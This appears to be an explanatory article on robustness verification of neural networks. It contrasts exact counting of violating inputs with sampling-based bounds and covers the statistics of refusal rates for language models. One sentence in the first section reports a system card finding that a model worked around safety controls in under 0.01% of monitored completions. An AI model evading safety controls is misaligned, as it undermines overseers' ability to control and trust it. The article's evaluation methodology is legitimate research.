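# Reporting the fraction of robust outputs: sampling versus exhaustive verification

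## What a percentage of robust outputs measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as medical scans into "benign" and "malignant". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic whose parameters come from training on examples. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small change to an input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can change a network's answer. Robustness verification means checking how vulnerable a particular model is to such changes. The same question arises for large language models, which write text and may respond acceptably to one request but badly to a reworded version of it.

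Such a check gives either a verdict (robust or not robust) or a percentage. The percentage is more informative, but only if the reader knows what the tester counted and how.

Checking a classifier's robustness requires choosing a perturbation region and a robustness property. The perturbation region is the set of changed versions of one input that the check covers, such as every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a fixed amount. The robustness property is the condition the outputs must meet, usually that the category stays the same. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) write the property as an implication: if the distance between the original and changed inputs is at most Δ, then their outputs are equal. Almost any network passes when Δ is tiny, but when Δ is very large, the changed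 input may belong to another category, and a different output would then be correct.

### From a verdict to a fraction

The traditional check tests whether the property holds for every input in the perturbation region, so a single violation is enough for a "no". Meng and colleagues point out that this result describes the worst case and leaves the percentage of violating inputs unknown.

Suppose a classifier reads two whole-number measurements from a tissue sample and labels the sample benign or malignant. Each measurement may be off by up to 10 units in either direction, so the perturbation region around one patient's sample contains 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of values, including the original pair. Network A changes its label on 2 of these pairs, and network B changes its label on 198. Both fail the yes-or-no test, so a hospital could not use that test to choose between them.

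Downing and Bultan (2023), in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, propose a measure that does separate them, the robust fraction:

R = robust cases / all cases

For network A, R is 439/441, or 99.5%. For network B, it is 243/441, or 55.1%. The violation rate is one minus R, so 0.5% for A and 44.9% for B. Another common measure, the distance from the original input to the nearest violating one, might not distinguish the two networks. That distance could be three units in both, even though A has only one other violating input and B has 197.

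Downing and Bultan accept that a yes-or-no verdict is enough for outcomes that must never occur. They argue for counting in systems that nobody expects to be perfect. Any lane-detection network will fail in heavy enough rain, as human drivers do, so a buyer comparing several networks wants to know which one makes the fewest mistakes in bad weather.

Counting also treats all 441 pairs as equally likely, but real measurement errors rarely are. If an error of one unit is much more common than an error of ten, and network A's two violating pairs are close to the original, its violation rate in use will be above 0.5%. A tester can instead specify a probability distribution over the inputs and define R as the probability that an input drawn from it satisfies the property. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets up the problem this way. The distribution is then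 part of the result, because changing it can change R for the same network.

An attacker searches for violations instead of drawing inputs at random. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore distinguishes adversarial robustness, which requires that no input in the region changes the output, from probabilistic robustness, which concerns how often a random input does. An R of 99.5% is reassuring about random measurement error, but it offers no assurance against an attacker who can try all 441 pairs, because that attacker will find one that changes the output.

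### Four quantities that share a name

"Percent robust" has at least four meanings in published results. Two are used mainly for classifiers and two for language models, where the input is a prompt, the text a user sends. All four need an oracle, which decides whether an output satisfies the property. For an image classifier, the oracle only compares two labels. For a language model, it may be a word filter, a second neural network or a human moderator.

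| Quantity | One case is | The case passes when |
|---|---|---|
| Region share | one changed version of a single input | the output stays the same |
| Robust accuracy | one test example together with its whole perturbation region | the classification is correct throughout the region |
| Prompt share | one prompt from a stated collection | the model's behavior on it is acceptable |
| Response probability | one possible response to a single prompt, weighted by its likelihood | the response is acceptable |

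The region share and robust accuracy can differ by nearly 100 percentage points. Suppose network A correctly classifies the samples of 100 patients, and each patient's region contains two violating pairs. The region share is 99.5% for every patient, but robust accuracy, the main figure usually reported for image classifiers, is zero because every region contains a violation.

Companies that release language models tend to publish results as a share of prompts. OpenAI's *path to astra*, for example, gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests come from OpenAI's own collection, and a different collection could give a quite different percentage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working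 around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Those completions are everyday output, most of it presumably from work that offered little occasion to break a rule, so the 0.01% can't be compared directly with a failure rate on deliberately harmful requests.

Response probability is a separate quantity because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as the probability that the oracle labels the response to one fixed prompt as harmful. Applying a threshold to response probability gives a fraction of prompts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa,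 Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt risky when the probability of an acceptable response falls below a chosen value, and can then report what fraction of prompts is risky.

Without such a threshold, the prompt share depends on how many responses the tester draws per prompt. Suppose a model gives an acceptable response 99% of the time on every prompt in a collection, and the tester fails any prompt with at least one bad response. A tester who draws five responses per prompt will find about 95% of the prompts acceptable (0.99^5), while one who draws 300 from the same model will find about 5% acceptable (0.99^300).

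Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found this ambiguity in Anthropic's report on its older Claude 2 model. Anthropic counted four failures in 328 prompts. It had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many of those were harmful. We therefore know that 98.8% of prompts passed, but not what share of responses were acceptable. The share of responses arguably matters more, because users receive responses.

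### Accounting for every case

Exhaustive verification is any method whose result accounts for every case in the stated set. The most direct way is to run the model on each case. For the two-measurement classifier, that takes 441 runs, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. With twenty measurements, each still varying by up to 10 units, the region holds 21^20 inputs, about 2.8 × 10^26. At a billion runs per second, running them all would take nearly nine billion years.

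Symbolic counting translates the network into mathematical constraints and computes how many inputs solve them, without running the network on each input. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we fix which of the two each unit does, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and the violating inputs form flat-sided solids whose size software can compute. A network with n such units has up to 2^n combinations to consider, which is 16 for the four-unit network that Meng and colleagues use as an illustration and more than a quadrillion for one with 50 units. Most combinations never occur inside a small perturbation region, which is why exact counting tools work on some small classifiers. In general, though, even finding a single violation is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm avoids a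 worst-case running time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting all the violations is #P-complete, the equivalent for counting problems, which is generally thought to be harder still.

Downing and Bultan note that even "exact" volume computations treat inputs as real numbers, whereas a computer stores them with a limited number of digits. They add that counting the stored values directly is extremely difficult. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Meel and colleagues deliberately count approximately, with an error that the user controls and a small chance that the estimate misses by more.

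The remaining approach computes a lower and an upper bound on R. The verifier analyzes groups of inputs at once and separates those it has proved to satisfy the property, those it has proved to violate it, and those it has not yet settled. Suppose it has proved that 400 of the 441 pairs for a network C keep their label and 10 do not, with 31 still open. Then R is at least 400/441, or 90.7%, and at most 431/441, or 97.7%. These bounds are certain, provided the verifier's assumptions about the network and its arithmetic hold, and the gap between them is the unresolved share, here 7.0%. The verifier can stop if the hospital requires 90%, but if the hospital requires 95%, the verifier has to divide the open group into smaller pieces and try again. When the verifier divides the input region itself, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of input features, as *Probabilistic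 Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also notes in its account of earlier work.

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies these terms to claims of the form "R is at least 95%". A sound method confirms such a claim only when it is true, and a complete method confirms it whenever it is true. Neither property is enough alone, since a program that always returned "not proved" would be sound and one that always returned "proved" would be complete. For large networks, developers usually have to choose between the two, and most keep soundness. Their tools may fail to prove that a robust network is robust, but they do not pass a network that violates the property. When a method computes bounds on R, soundness means that the interval always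 contains R, and completeness means that, given enough time, the interval will shrink far enough to confirm any true claim.

### Estimating from samples

A tester using sampling draws cases at random, runs the model on each, counts the violations and infers the violation rate in the whole set or distribution. The estimate needs an error margin and a confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give an interval containing the true rate if repeated on fresh samples.

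The standard interval for this job dates from 1934 and bears the names of Clopper and Pearson. If the true violation rate is v, the chance of exactly j violations in n independent samples is

C(n, j) × v^j × (1 − v)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n. Suppose the tester has seen k violations. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of v at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which k or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. The interval thus keeps every rate that would not make the observed count a surprise. For the four failures in 328 Claude 2 prompts, Kaur computes a range of 0.33% to 3.09% around the observed 1.2%.

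The exact interval's actual confidence level never drops below the stated one, but the interval is wider than the better approximate ones, by about 1/n on average (Thulin, 2013, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*). This extra width is a minor drawback compared with the failings of the textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. When the tester sees no violations, the textbook margin shrinks to zero, as though the model had been proved perfect. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of normal approximation for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

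A run without violations deserves its own formula, since it is the result that developers most like to report. The chance of n clean samples in a row is (1 − v)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for v gives the zero-failure bound:

v ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence

After 100 clean samples the bound is 2.95%, and after 1,000 it is 0.30%. Medical researchers use the shortcut 3/n, the "rule of three", which gives nearly the same numbers. To get the bound below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 clean samples. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives this figure for the false alarms of an AI-text detector on human documents. Getting below one in a million takes 2,995,731 clean samples. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as many samples, and a single failure in the sample raises the number needed for the 0.1% bound from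 2,995 to about 4,740.

These figures use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval splits the allowance equally between the two sides, so 0.05 becomes 0.025 in the formula and the 0.1% target requires 3,688 clean samples. Reports do not always state which version they use.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or of the perturbation region. Three thousand samples support the same statement about 441 inputs as about 10^26, which is the great attraction of sampling. The formula assumes that the draws are independent and that the tester fixed their number in advance. Someone who keeps testing until the result looks good needs a different calculation. Prompts written from shared templates also carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. By a standard correction that Kaur cites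 as a rough guide, 3,000 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones. The bound also applies only to the population that the samples come from. If users send other kinds of prompts, a test that finds no violations does not bound the violation rate they will encounter, unless the tester can say how the two populations are related.

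The 95% describes how often the procedure would produce a correct bound over many repetitions. It does not mean that this model's violation rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. Calculating that probability would require a judgment about how likely different rates were before the test.

### Why clean samples never prove a rate of zero

The bound 1 − 0.05^(1/n) shrinks as n grows, but it is above zero for every n, and raising the confidence level only makes it larger. It stays above zero because a sample with no violations could come from a perfect model or from one whose violations the tester happened to miss. AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% would get through 520 independent trials without a failure 59.4% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.01% would do so 94.9%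 of the time.

The two-measurement example has the same problem on a smaller scale. A tester who draws 50 pairs at random from network A's region will miss both violating pairs about 80% of the time. Drawing without repeats doesn't remove the problem until the tester has run every input. If exactly one of N inputs violates the property, the chance of missing it after n distinct draws is 1 − n/N, which reaches zero only when n equals N, so even if 440 of 441 pairs pass, the last one could still be the violation.

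A single input that changes the label proves that R is below 100%, however the tester found it, so sampling can disprove full robustness but cannot prove it. Medicine has long applied the same rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide to reviewing medical studies, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause the suspected harm, and recommends reporting the 3/n limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions, in text added six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

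According to Downing and Bultan, symbolic methods can distinguish a fully robust region from one with a few violations, but they are hard to scale to networks of realistic size. Sampling works on very large networks but struggles to make that distinction. When robustness is well below 100%, as with network B, sampling gives a usable figure much faster, and a proof would add little to the decision. Downing and Bultan suggest combining the two, reserving symbolic analysis for regions where R is close to 100% and the last few violations matter.

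## Exact counts for small medical classifiers

VerQ2 counts how many inputs in a perturbation region change a small neural network's output. Downing, Eiers and colleagues introduced the program in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks* (2024). It is designed for quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits. This saves memory and power, making the networks attractive for devices like medical implants. The main test networks use 22 measurements of a person's voice to classify whether that person has Parkinson's disease.

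Quantization also limits the inputs to a finite set, which VerQ2 can count exactly, whereas the volume computations in the previous section treat inputs as real numbers. The test networks use 8-bit numbers with four bits after the binary point, so stored values are 1/16 apart. The researchers scale each voice measurement to between −1 and 1, which leaves 33 possible values. A region in which two measurements can take any value therefore holds 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs. If 11 measurements can each move by up to 0.2, the region holds roughly three billion.

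### One branch for each case of each unit

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of particular inputs and follows every path the program could take. In these networks, the paths divide at the units, which are ReLUs as in the previous section but with a third case. If a unit's sum is larger than the number format can store, the unit outputs the largest storable number. VerQ2 opens one branch per case and records the inequality an input must satisfy to take that branch. Together, the inequalities along a path form its path constraint.

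Before following a branch, VerQ2 passes the path constraint to the constraint solver Z3, which searches for an input that satisfies all the inequalities. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, VerQ2 drops the branch and any further branches from it.

The two-measurement tissue classifier from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Let x and y be the errors in the two measurements, each a whole number from −10 to 10, which gives 441 pairs. Suppose the network has a single hidden unit that computes 2x + y − 20, that the network caps values at 127, and that the label changes when the unit outputs 9 or more.

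- Where 2x + y − 20 is zero or less, the unit outputs 0 and the label cannot change. This branch settles 411 of the 441 pairs in one step.
- The sum never exceeds 10, so no pair reaches the cap of 127, and the solver discards that branch.
- In the remaining branch, the label changes only if 2x + y is at least 29. Two pairs satisfy this, (10, 9) and (10, 10).

The network therefore has two violations, so R is 439/441. Counting the inputs that satisfy a constraint is called model counting. VerQ2 does this at each leaf, the end of a surviving path, after adding the condition that the label has changed.

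In practice, quantized units also round their results. Multiplying two numbers with four bits after the binary point gives a number with eight, which the network rounds back to four. VerQ2 converts all values to integers (2.75 becomes 44) and includes the rounding in the path constraint. This avoids errors that can arise when a verifier treats stored values as real numbers.

With three cases per unit, a network with two hidden layers of 15 units and two outputs has up to 3^32 paths, or nearly two quadrillion, though few of them are possible inside a small region. VerQ2 also saves solver calls by tracking whether each value must be positive or negative, since the sign alone often decides the branch. It saves more by checking whether an existing solution still fits the new constraint. These shortcuts made it 1.43 times as fast on average on Parkinson's networks with three varying measurements,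 but only 1.13 times as fast on breast cancer diagnosis networks with five of 30 measurements varying.

### Why it is cheaper to count failures

Z3 finds one solution at a time. To count the violations at a leaf, VerQ2 uses Z3 to find a violating input, adds a constraint that rules this input out, and repeats until none is left. The amount of computation depends on how many violating inputs there are.

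In one Parkinson's region of 2,951,578,112 inputs, VerQ2 found exactly 374 violations. This took 374 successful searches, plus the unsuccessful ones that showed each leaf had no more. Counting the inputs that keep their label would have given the same R but taken nearly three billion searches. In a fully robust region, VerQ2 only has to show that no leaf contains a violation.

Some model counters compute a total without listing the solutions. Downing and colleagues tried three on small networks that classify iris flowers. The best, ABC, took an average of 265 seconds to count the leaves, while the Z3 loop took 49 seconds. The other two could not finish simple leaf constraints in an hour. ABC was much quicker at counting the region itself, which involves simpler constraints, so VerQ2 uses it for that.

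The loop does badly when there are many violations. If VerQ2 has to stop early, the violations it has found are genuine, so R can be at most the share of inputs left after excluding them. In a region of 3,855,122,432 inputs, it stopped after 10,179 violations and reported that R was at most 0.9999974. The true R could be far lower than this nearly perfect score, and a hospital needs a lower bound, which this result does not give. If VerQ2 used the 30 minutes that the researchers allowed in their main tests, it found about six violations a second. At that pace, it would take about 11 weeks to count every violation in a region of this size with an R of 99%.

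### The 160 test regions

For the main test, Downing and colleagues trained 16 Parkinson's networks, with 15 to 70 hidden units in one to three layers, and chose ten regions for each. In every region, 11 of the 22 measurements could move by up to 0.2. They compared VerQ2's time with the time needed to run the network on every input.

| VerQ2's result | Regions | VerQ2, average time | Running every input (extrapolated) |
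|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the region is fully robust | 114 | 56 s | 80,821 s |
| Exact count, with R below 100% | 5 | 74 s | 90,262 s |
| Upper bound on R only | 41 | 1,088 s | 91,523 s |

VerQ2 proved each of the 114 robust regions in about a minute, while running every input would have taken more than 22 hours. An ordinary yes-or-no verifier for quantized networks could in principle have settled those 114 too, because they contain no counterexamples to count. VerQ2's ability to count matters for the other 46 regions, and it finished the count in only five of them.

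The 22 hours are also an extrapolation. The researchers multiplied the average time per input by the number of inputs, and the result implies a speed of roughly 40,000 inputs a second. That is slow for networks this small. A network with two hidden layers of 15 units needs 585 multiplications per input, or about 1.7 trillion for the region with 374 violations, which a current graphics processor could finish in minutes at most. Running every input is therefore more competitive at this size than it appears from the table, but it becomes impractical as more measurements vary. With all 22 varying and seven values for each, the region would hold about 3.9 × 10^18 inputs. VerQ2's advantage should be greatest there, but the published tests vary at most 11 measurements.

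### Looking for 374 failures by sampling

The violation rate in the region with 374 violations is 374/2,951,578,112, or about one in 7.9 million. The chance that a million random samples miss all of them is

(1 − 374/2,951,578,112)^1,000,000 ≈ 88%

A tester needs about 24 million samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. A million samples with no violations would give a zero-failure bound of about 3 in a million, which would still allow about 8,800 violations in this region.

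Estimating the number of violations takes more draws than finding one. To get within 10% of the true rate at 95% confidence, the tester has to see about 384 violations, which would take around three billion draws. The whole region contains slightly fewer inputs than that, so running every input would be simpler.

The importance of these 374 inputs depends on how the network is used. If measurement errors are random and spread evenly over the region, the network will change its answer once in 7.9 million readings on average. Downing and colleagues report the accuracy of only two Parkinson's networks, and these misdiagnose between a tenth and a sixth of their test recordings, which seems a much more pressing problem. The exact count matters more if somebody might choose the inputs deliberately, because proof that the count is zero would rule out an attack within the region.

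Downing and colleagues also compared VerQ2 with random sampling. For each region, they sampled inputs without repeats for as long as VerQ2 had taken and counted the violations they found. VerQ2 did better overall, even when they left out the fully robust regions. In *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Downing (2023) had reported a similar test of an early version with a ten-minute limit, in which the symbolic method did better in over half of the cases.

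This scoring favors VerQ2, because a sampler can estimate R without listing violations. If a quarter of the inputs in a region fail, 300 random draws are enough to estimate R to within about five percentage points. VerQ2's partial list might cover only a tiny part of the failures there.

The comparison with PROVERO, the sampling tool from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, is more informative. PROVERO tests whether the violation rate is below a threshold the user picks, at a chosen confidence level. The original program could not handle fixed-point inputs or regions defined by inequalities between measurements, so Downing and colleagues reimplemented it. They also put it inside a binary search that starts with a threshold of 0.5 and repeatedly adjusts it to narrow the range containing R. They set the confidence level to 99%, the precision to 0.001 and the time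 limit to 30 minutes.

In the 119 regions where VerQ2 had an exact result, PROVERO used its full 30 minutes and narrowed R to a range 0.00195 wide on average. This is 1/512, or the full range halved nine times, and one more halving would have met the target. Such a range is narrow enough for many purposes, but in a region of three billion inputs it covers almost six million of them, so it cannot distinguish 374 violations from none.

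PROVERO did better in the 41 regions where VerQ2 ran out of time or its solver stopped without an answer. VerQ2's upper bound on R was higher than PROVERO's by 0.056 on average. Downing and colleagues consider that a small difference, and VerQ2 stopped sooner (after 1,088 seconds on average, against 1,715). But 5.6% of three billion inputs is about 170 million violations that VerQ2 had not found. PROVERO's search can also supply a lower bound on R, which VerQ2 does not provide in these cases. However, the comparison used a reimplementation of PROVERO, and PROVERO's designers did not intend it to search for R.

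### Two networks and a choice of summary

Even exact counts do not establish which of two networks is more robust. Downing and colleagues compare two Parkinson's networks, A and B, which are unrelated to the hypothetical tissue classifiers of the same names in the previous section. Network A has one hidden layer of 60 units, and network B has two hidden layers of 15 units each. In each region, two of the 22 voice measurements can take any value in their range.

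| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among 1,089 inputs, one patient | 12 | 273 |
| R for that patient | 0.989 | 0.749 |
| Average R over 11 regions | 0.904 | 0.954 |
| Lowest R among the 11 regions | 0.427 | 0.749 |
| Accuracy on test recordings | 84.21% | 89.47% |

A buyer who saw only the count for the one patient would choose network A, which has 12 violations to B's 273, but the average and the minimum both favor B. The single patient is misleading, apparently because it comes from the region where B performs worst. B's R for this patient (816 of 1,089 inputs, or 0.749) matches B's lowest R. In one region, network A keeps its label on fewer than half of the inputs.

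Downing and colleagues leave the choice open because one input may matter more to the user than the average. That could be reasonable if the input represents a common type of patient. Without such a reason, the case for B looks stronger.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The counts are exact for these 11 regions, but any claim about patients in general would be a sampling estimate based on 11 cases. The perturbations are also large. When two voice measurements can take any value, some of the changed recordings may resemble those of a healthy speaker, in which case a new label would not be a mistake.

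### Why counting is harder than deciding

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, compare deciding whether a region is robust with exact counting, using a search tree whose nodes are pieces of the region. Deciding may require visiting only part of the tree, because the verifier can stop at the first violation, but exact counting requires visiting all of it.

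This is how the gap between NP-complete and #P-complete problems appears in practice. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves its counting result by converting any formula of a standard logical type into a network and a property, so that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count the solutions of every such formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The match has to be one-to-one because a conversion that produced several violations per solution could still show correctly whether a solution exists, but would give the wrong count.

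Even deciding whether a quantized network satisfies a property can be harder than NP-completeness suggests. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that this problem is PSPACE-hard when the property refers to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

These are worst-case results, and VerQ2 can still finish in a minute on a favorable region. But exact counting can be slow even on small networks. The exact counter in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* splits the region and calls an ordinary verifier on each piece. It took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and had not finished after 24 hours on networks with the same hidden layers but five inputs.

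The same paper therefore offers an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples violations, splits the region so that about half of them fall on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. It then scales the count back up and applies a safety factor to get a lower bound. After 350 runs, the chance that the bound is wrong is at most 2^−7, or about 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound.

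CountingProVe took five hours to place the violation rate of a ten-input network between 74.25% and 77.23%. It took four hours to give a range of 2.35% to 5.22% for one of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden units, and the exact counter timed out on every one listed. CountingProVe calls a verifier but also relies on random choices, so its ranges hold only at a stated confidence level and are not proven bounds.

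### Approximate counts for binarized networks

Before VerQ2, researchers had made most progress on binarized networks, the extreme case of quantization, in which every weight and unit output is either +1 or −1. Such a network translates directly into a logical formula. NPAQ, a 2019 tool by Baluta, Meel and colleagues, passes this formula to an approximate model counter.

The counter adds random conditions to the formula, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions. After ten conditions, roughly one solution in 1,024 is left. Once few enough remain to list, the counter counts them and doubles the result once for each condition it added. With NPAQ's default settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time.

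This guarantee is loose for large counts but strong for small ones. If NPAQ could handle the Parkinson's region, which has 374 violations, it would report a number between 208 and 673 in at least 80% of runs. A sampler would need tens of millions of draws to find one violation. On three questions, tightening the permitted error from 80% to 10% made NPAQ between 11 and 26 times slower but hardly changed the answers, so the default results may be more accurate than the guarantee requires.

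NPAQ handled networks with up to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 units and at most 51,410 parameters. It completed 1,025 of 1,056 queries within a limit of 24 hours each. The robustness tests used networks that classified handwritten digits in 10 × 10 black-and-white images, with up to five pixels flipped. The least accurate network (76%) changed its output on 22.3% of the images with exactly five flipped pixels, and the most accurate one (88%) on 38.7%. However, NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 starting images for the more accurate network, so its average covers only the 13 that were easier to count. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the more accurate network was less robust.

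There are only about 75 million ways to flip five pixels out of 100, so a tester could have run all of them. Approximate counting was more clearly worthwhile for NPAQ's other questions. One set concerned how often a network's income prediction changes when only a person's gender, race or marital status changes. The data describes each person with 66 yes-or-no features, which allows up to 2^66 combinations, too many to run.

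### Progress since 2025

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a new counter on NPAQ's 960 robustness questions. It represents each unit as a single constraint instead of the many small logical clauses used by earlier tools. The new counter solved 868 of the questions, compared with 770 for a general approximate counter and 424 for Ganak, which counts exactly.

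Their tool can also write a certificate for each count, which a separate program checks. With 5,000 seconds allowed for each step, it produced fully checked results for 827 questions, compared with 41 for the earlier approach. The certificate shows that the counter ran correctly, but there is still a chance that the answer is wrong because the method is random. The checks also exposed a bug in the new solver that would have been hard to catch by ordinary testing. The networks are no larger than in 2019, and Yang and colleagues leave networks with more bits per number to future work.

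For networks with ordinary numbers, recent work has mostly moved from exact counts to probabilistic approximations. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) cites #P-hardness as the reason that listing all unsafe inputs takes too much computation. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, used exact counting only to check a sampling method called RoMA. RoMA perturbs an input at random, fits a bell curve to the network's confidence in the runner-up category, and calculates from the curve how often that category would win. Where the exact counter finished, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact counts. On ACAS Xu networks where the exact counter was still running after 24 hours, RoMA took less than 16 minutes.

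An error of up to 1% is acceptable for comparing networks like Parkinson's A and B, but far too large to detect 374 violations among three billion inputs. RoMA also depends on the bell curve fitting well, which the method tests but cannot guarantee. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) nevertheless propose RoMA for certifying AI systems, arguing that exact counting is still limited to networks of about 300 units.

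## Sampling with a statistical guarantee for large image classifiers

The exact counters in the previous section handle networks of up to about 300 units, while a modern image classifier has millions. PROVERO, the sampling tool that Downing and colleagues compared with VerQ2, avoids this limit by treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on randomly changed versions of an image and counts the label changes. It returns "yes" if the violation rate appears to be below the user's threshold and "no" if it appears to be above.

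### Two guarantees with a gap between them

In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, the user picks three numbers: a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If p is the true violation rate, PROVERO has two guarantees:

- When p ≤ θ, it returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- When p > θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

With θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%, PROVERO will answer "yes" in at least 99% of runs for a network with a violation rate of 0.8%, and "no" at least as often for one with a rate of 2%. If the rate is between 1% and 1.5%, neither guarantee applies and PROVERO may return either answer, however small δ is. Some gap is unavoidable, because distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 1.0001% would take an enormous number of samples.

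Because of this gap, a network with a violation rate of 1.4% could receive a "yes" every time, so the user can conclude only that the rate is at most θ + η, at 99% confidence. In one of PROVERO's main tests on handwritten digits, θ was 0.01% and η was 0.1%. A "yes" in that test supports only the conclusion that the violation rate is at most 0.11%, which is eleven times the threshold.

### What plain estimation costs

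The obvious way to answer a threshold question is to estimate p accurately and compare the estimate with the threshold. To see what this costs, PROVERO's designers use the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. The chance that the rate observed in N independent samples exceeds p by t or more is at most

e^(−N t² / 3p)

A similar bound, with 2 in place of 3, covers estimates that are too low. The tester needs the estimate to be within η/2 of the true rate, and then checks whether it is above or below θ + η/2. Substituting η/2 for t and requiring the chance of a larger error to be at most δ gives

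N ≥ 12 p ln(1/δ) / η²

The tester does not know p, but p cannot be more than 1, so 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples are always enough. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this comes to over 55 million. At 70.9 milliseconds per run, which the designers take from a published image classifier, the test would take a graphics processor more than 1,083 hours. Halving the tolerance η quadruples the number of samples, while cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% increases it by only half.

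However, plain estimation can need far fewer than 55 million samples. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verification by sampling, uses a different inequality that requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples for an error margin of ε. With ε = 0.0005, the same example needs about 10.6 million. The reported savings of PROVERO over plain estimation are therefore about five times larger than they would be if plain estimation used this inequality.

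### Proving and refuting intervals

PROVERO uses fewer samples by estimating the rate only precisely enough to tell whether it exceeds the threshold. If the true rate is 30% and the threshold is 10%, a rough estimate is enough.

The basic step is a test with two cutoffs, θ₁ and θ₂. It draws N samples and reports "low" or "high" depending on whether the observed rate falls below or above a point t between the cutoffs. The test must return "low" with probability at least 1 − δ when p ≤ θ₁, and "high" with the same probability when p > θ₂. By the Chernoff bounds, t must be at least √(3θ₁ ln(1/δ)/N) above θ₁ and at least √(2θ₂ ln(1/δ)/N) below θ₂. Both distances have to fit between the cutoffs, so adding them and solving for N gives

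N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² × ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

With δ = 0.01, a test between 0.15 and 0.25 takes fewer than 900 samples, while one between 0.1 and 0.101 takes about 4.6 million.

PROVERO therefore tries wide intervals first. Some are proving intervals, which lie entirely at or below θ. A "low" result on one of these rules out rates above θ, so PROVERO stops and returns "yes". A "high" result is inconclusive, because the rate could still be just under θ. Others are refuting intervals, which lie entirely at or above θ + η. PROVERO stops and returns "no" if the result on one of these is "high", while a "low" result is inconclusive.

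The designers illustrate this with a true rate of 0.3 and the same settings as before (θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01). A proving interval from 0.03 to 0.06 gives "high", so the search continues. A refuting interval from 0.15 to 0.25 also gives "high", and PROVERO returns "no". They put the cost at 4,246 samples, against more than 55 million for plain estimation. (Their published formulas suggest that a typical run would need even fewer, about 2,400.)

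The implemented version begins with the widest intervals, from 0 to θ and from θ + η to 1, and tests the two sides in turn. After each round it halves both intervals by moving their outer ends toward the threshold. Once they are no wider than η, it runs a final test on the gap between θ and θ + η. The procedure tends to finish early when a network's violation rate is far from the threshold, but it has to test every interval and then run the final test when the rate is close.

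Every test in this sequence could give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides the error allowance among them. The number of tests is at most

n = 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η)

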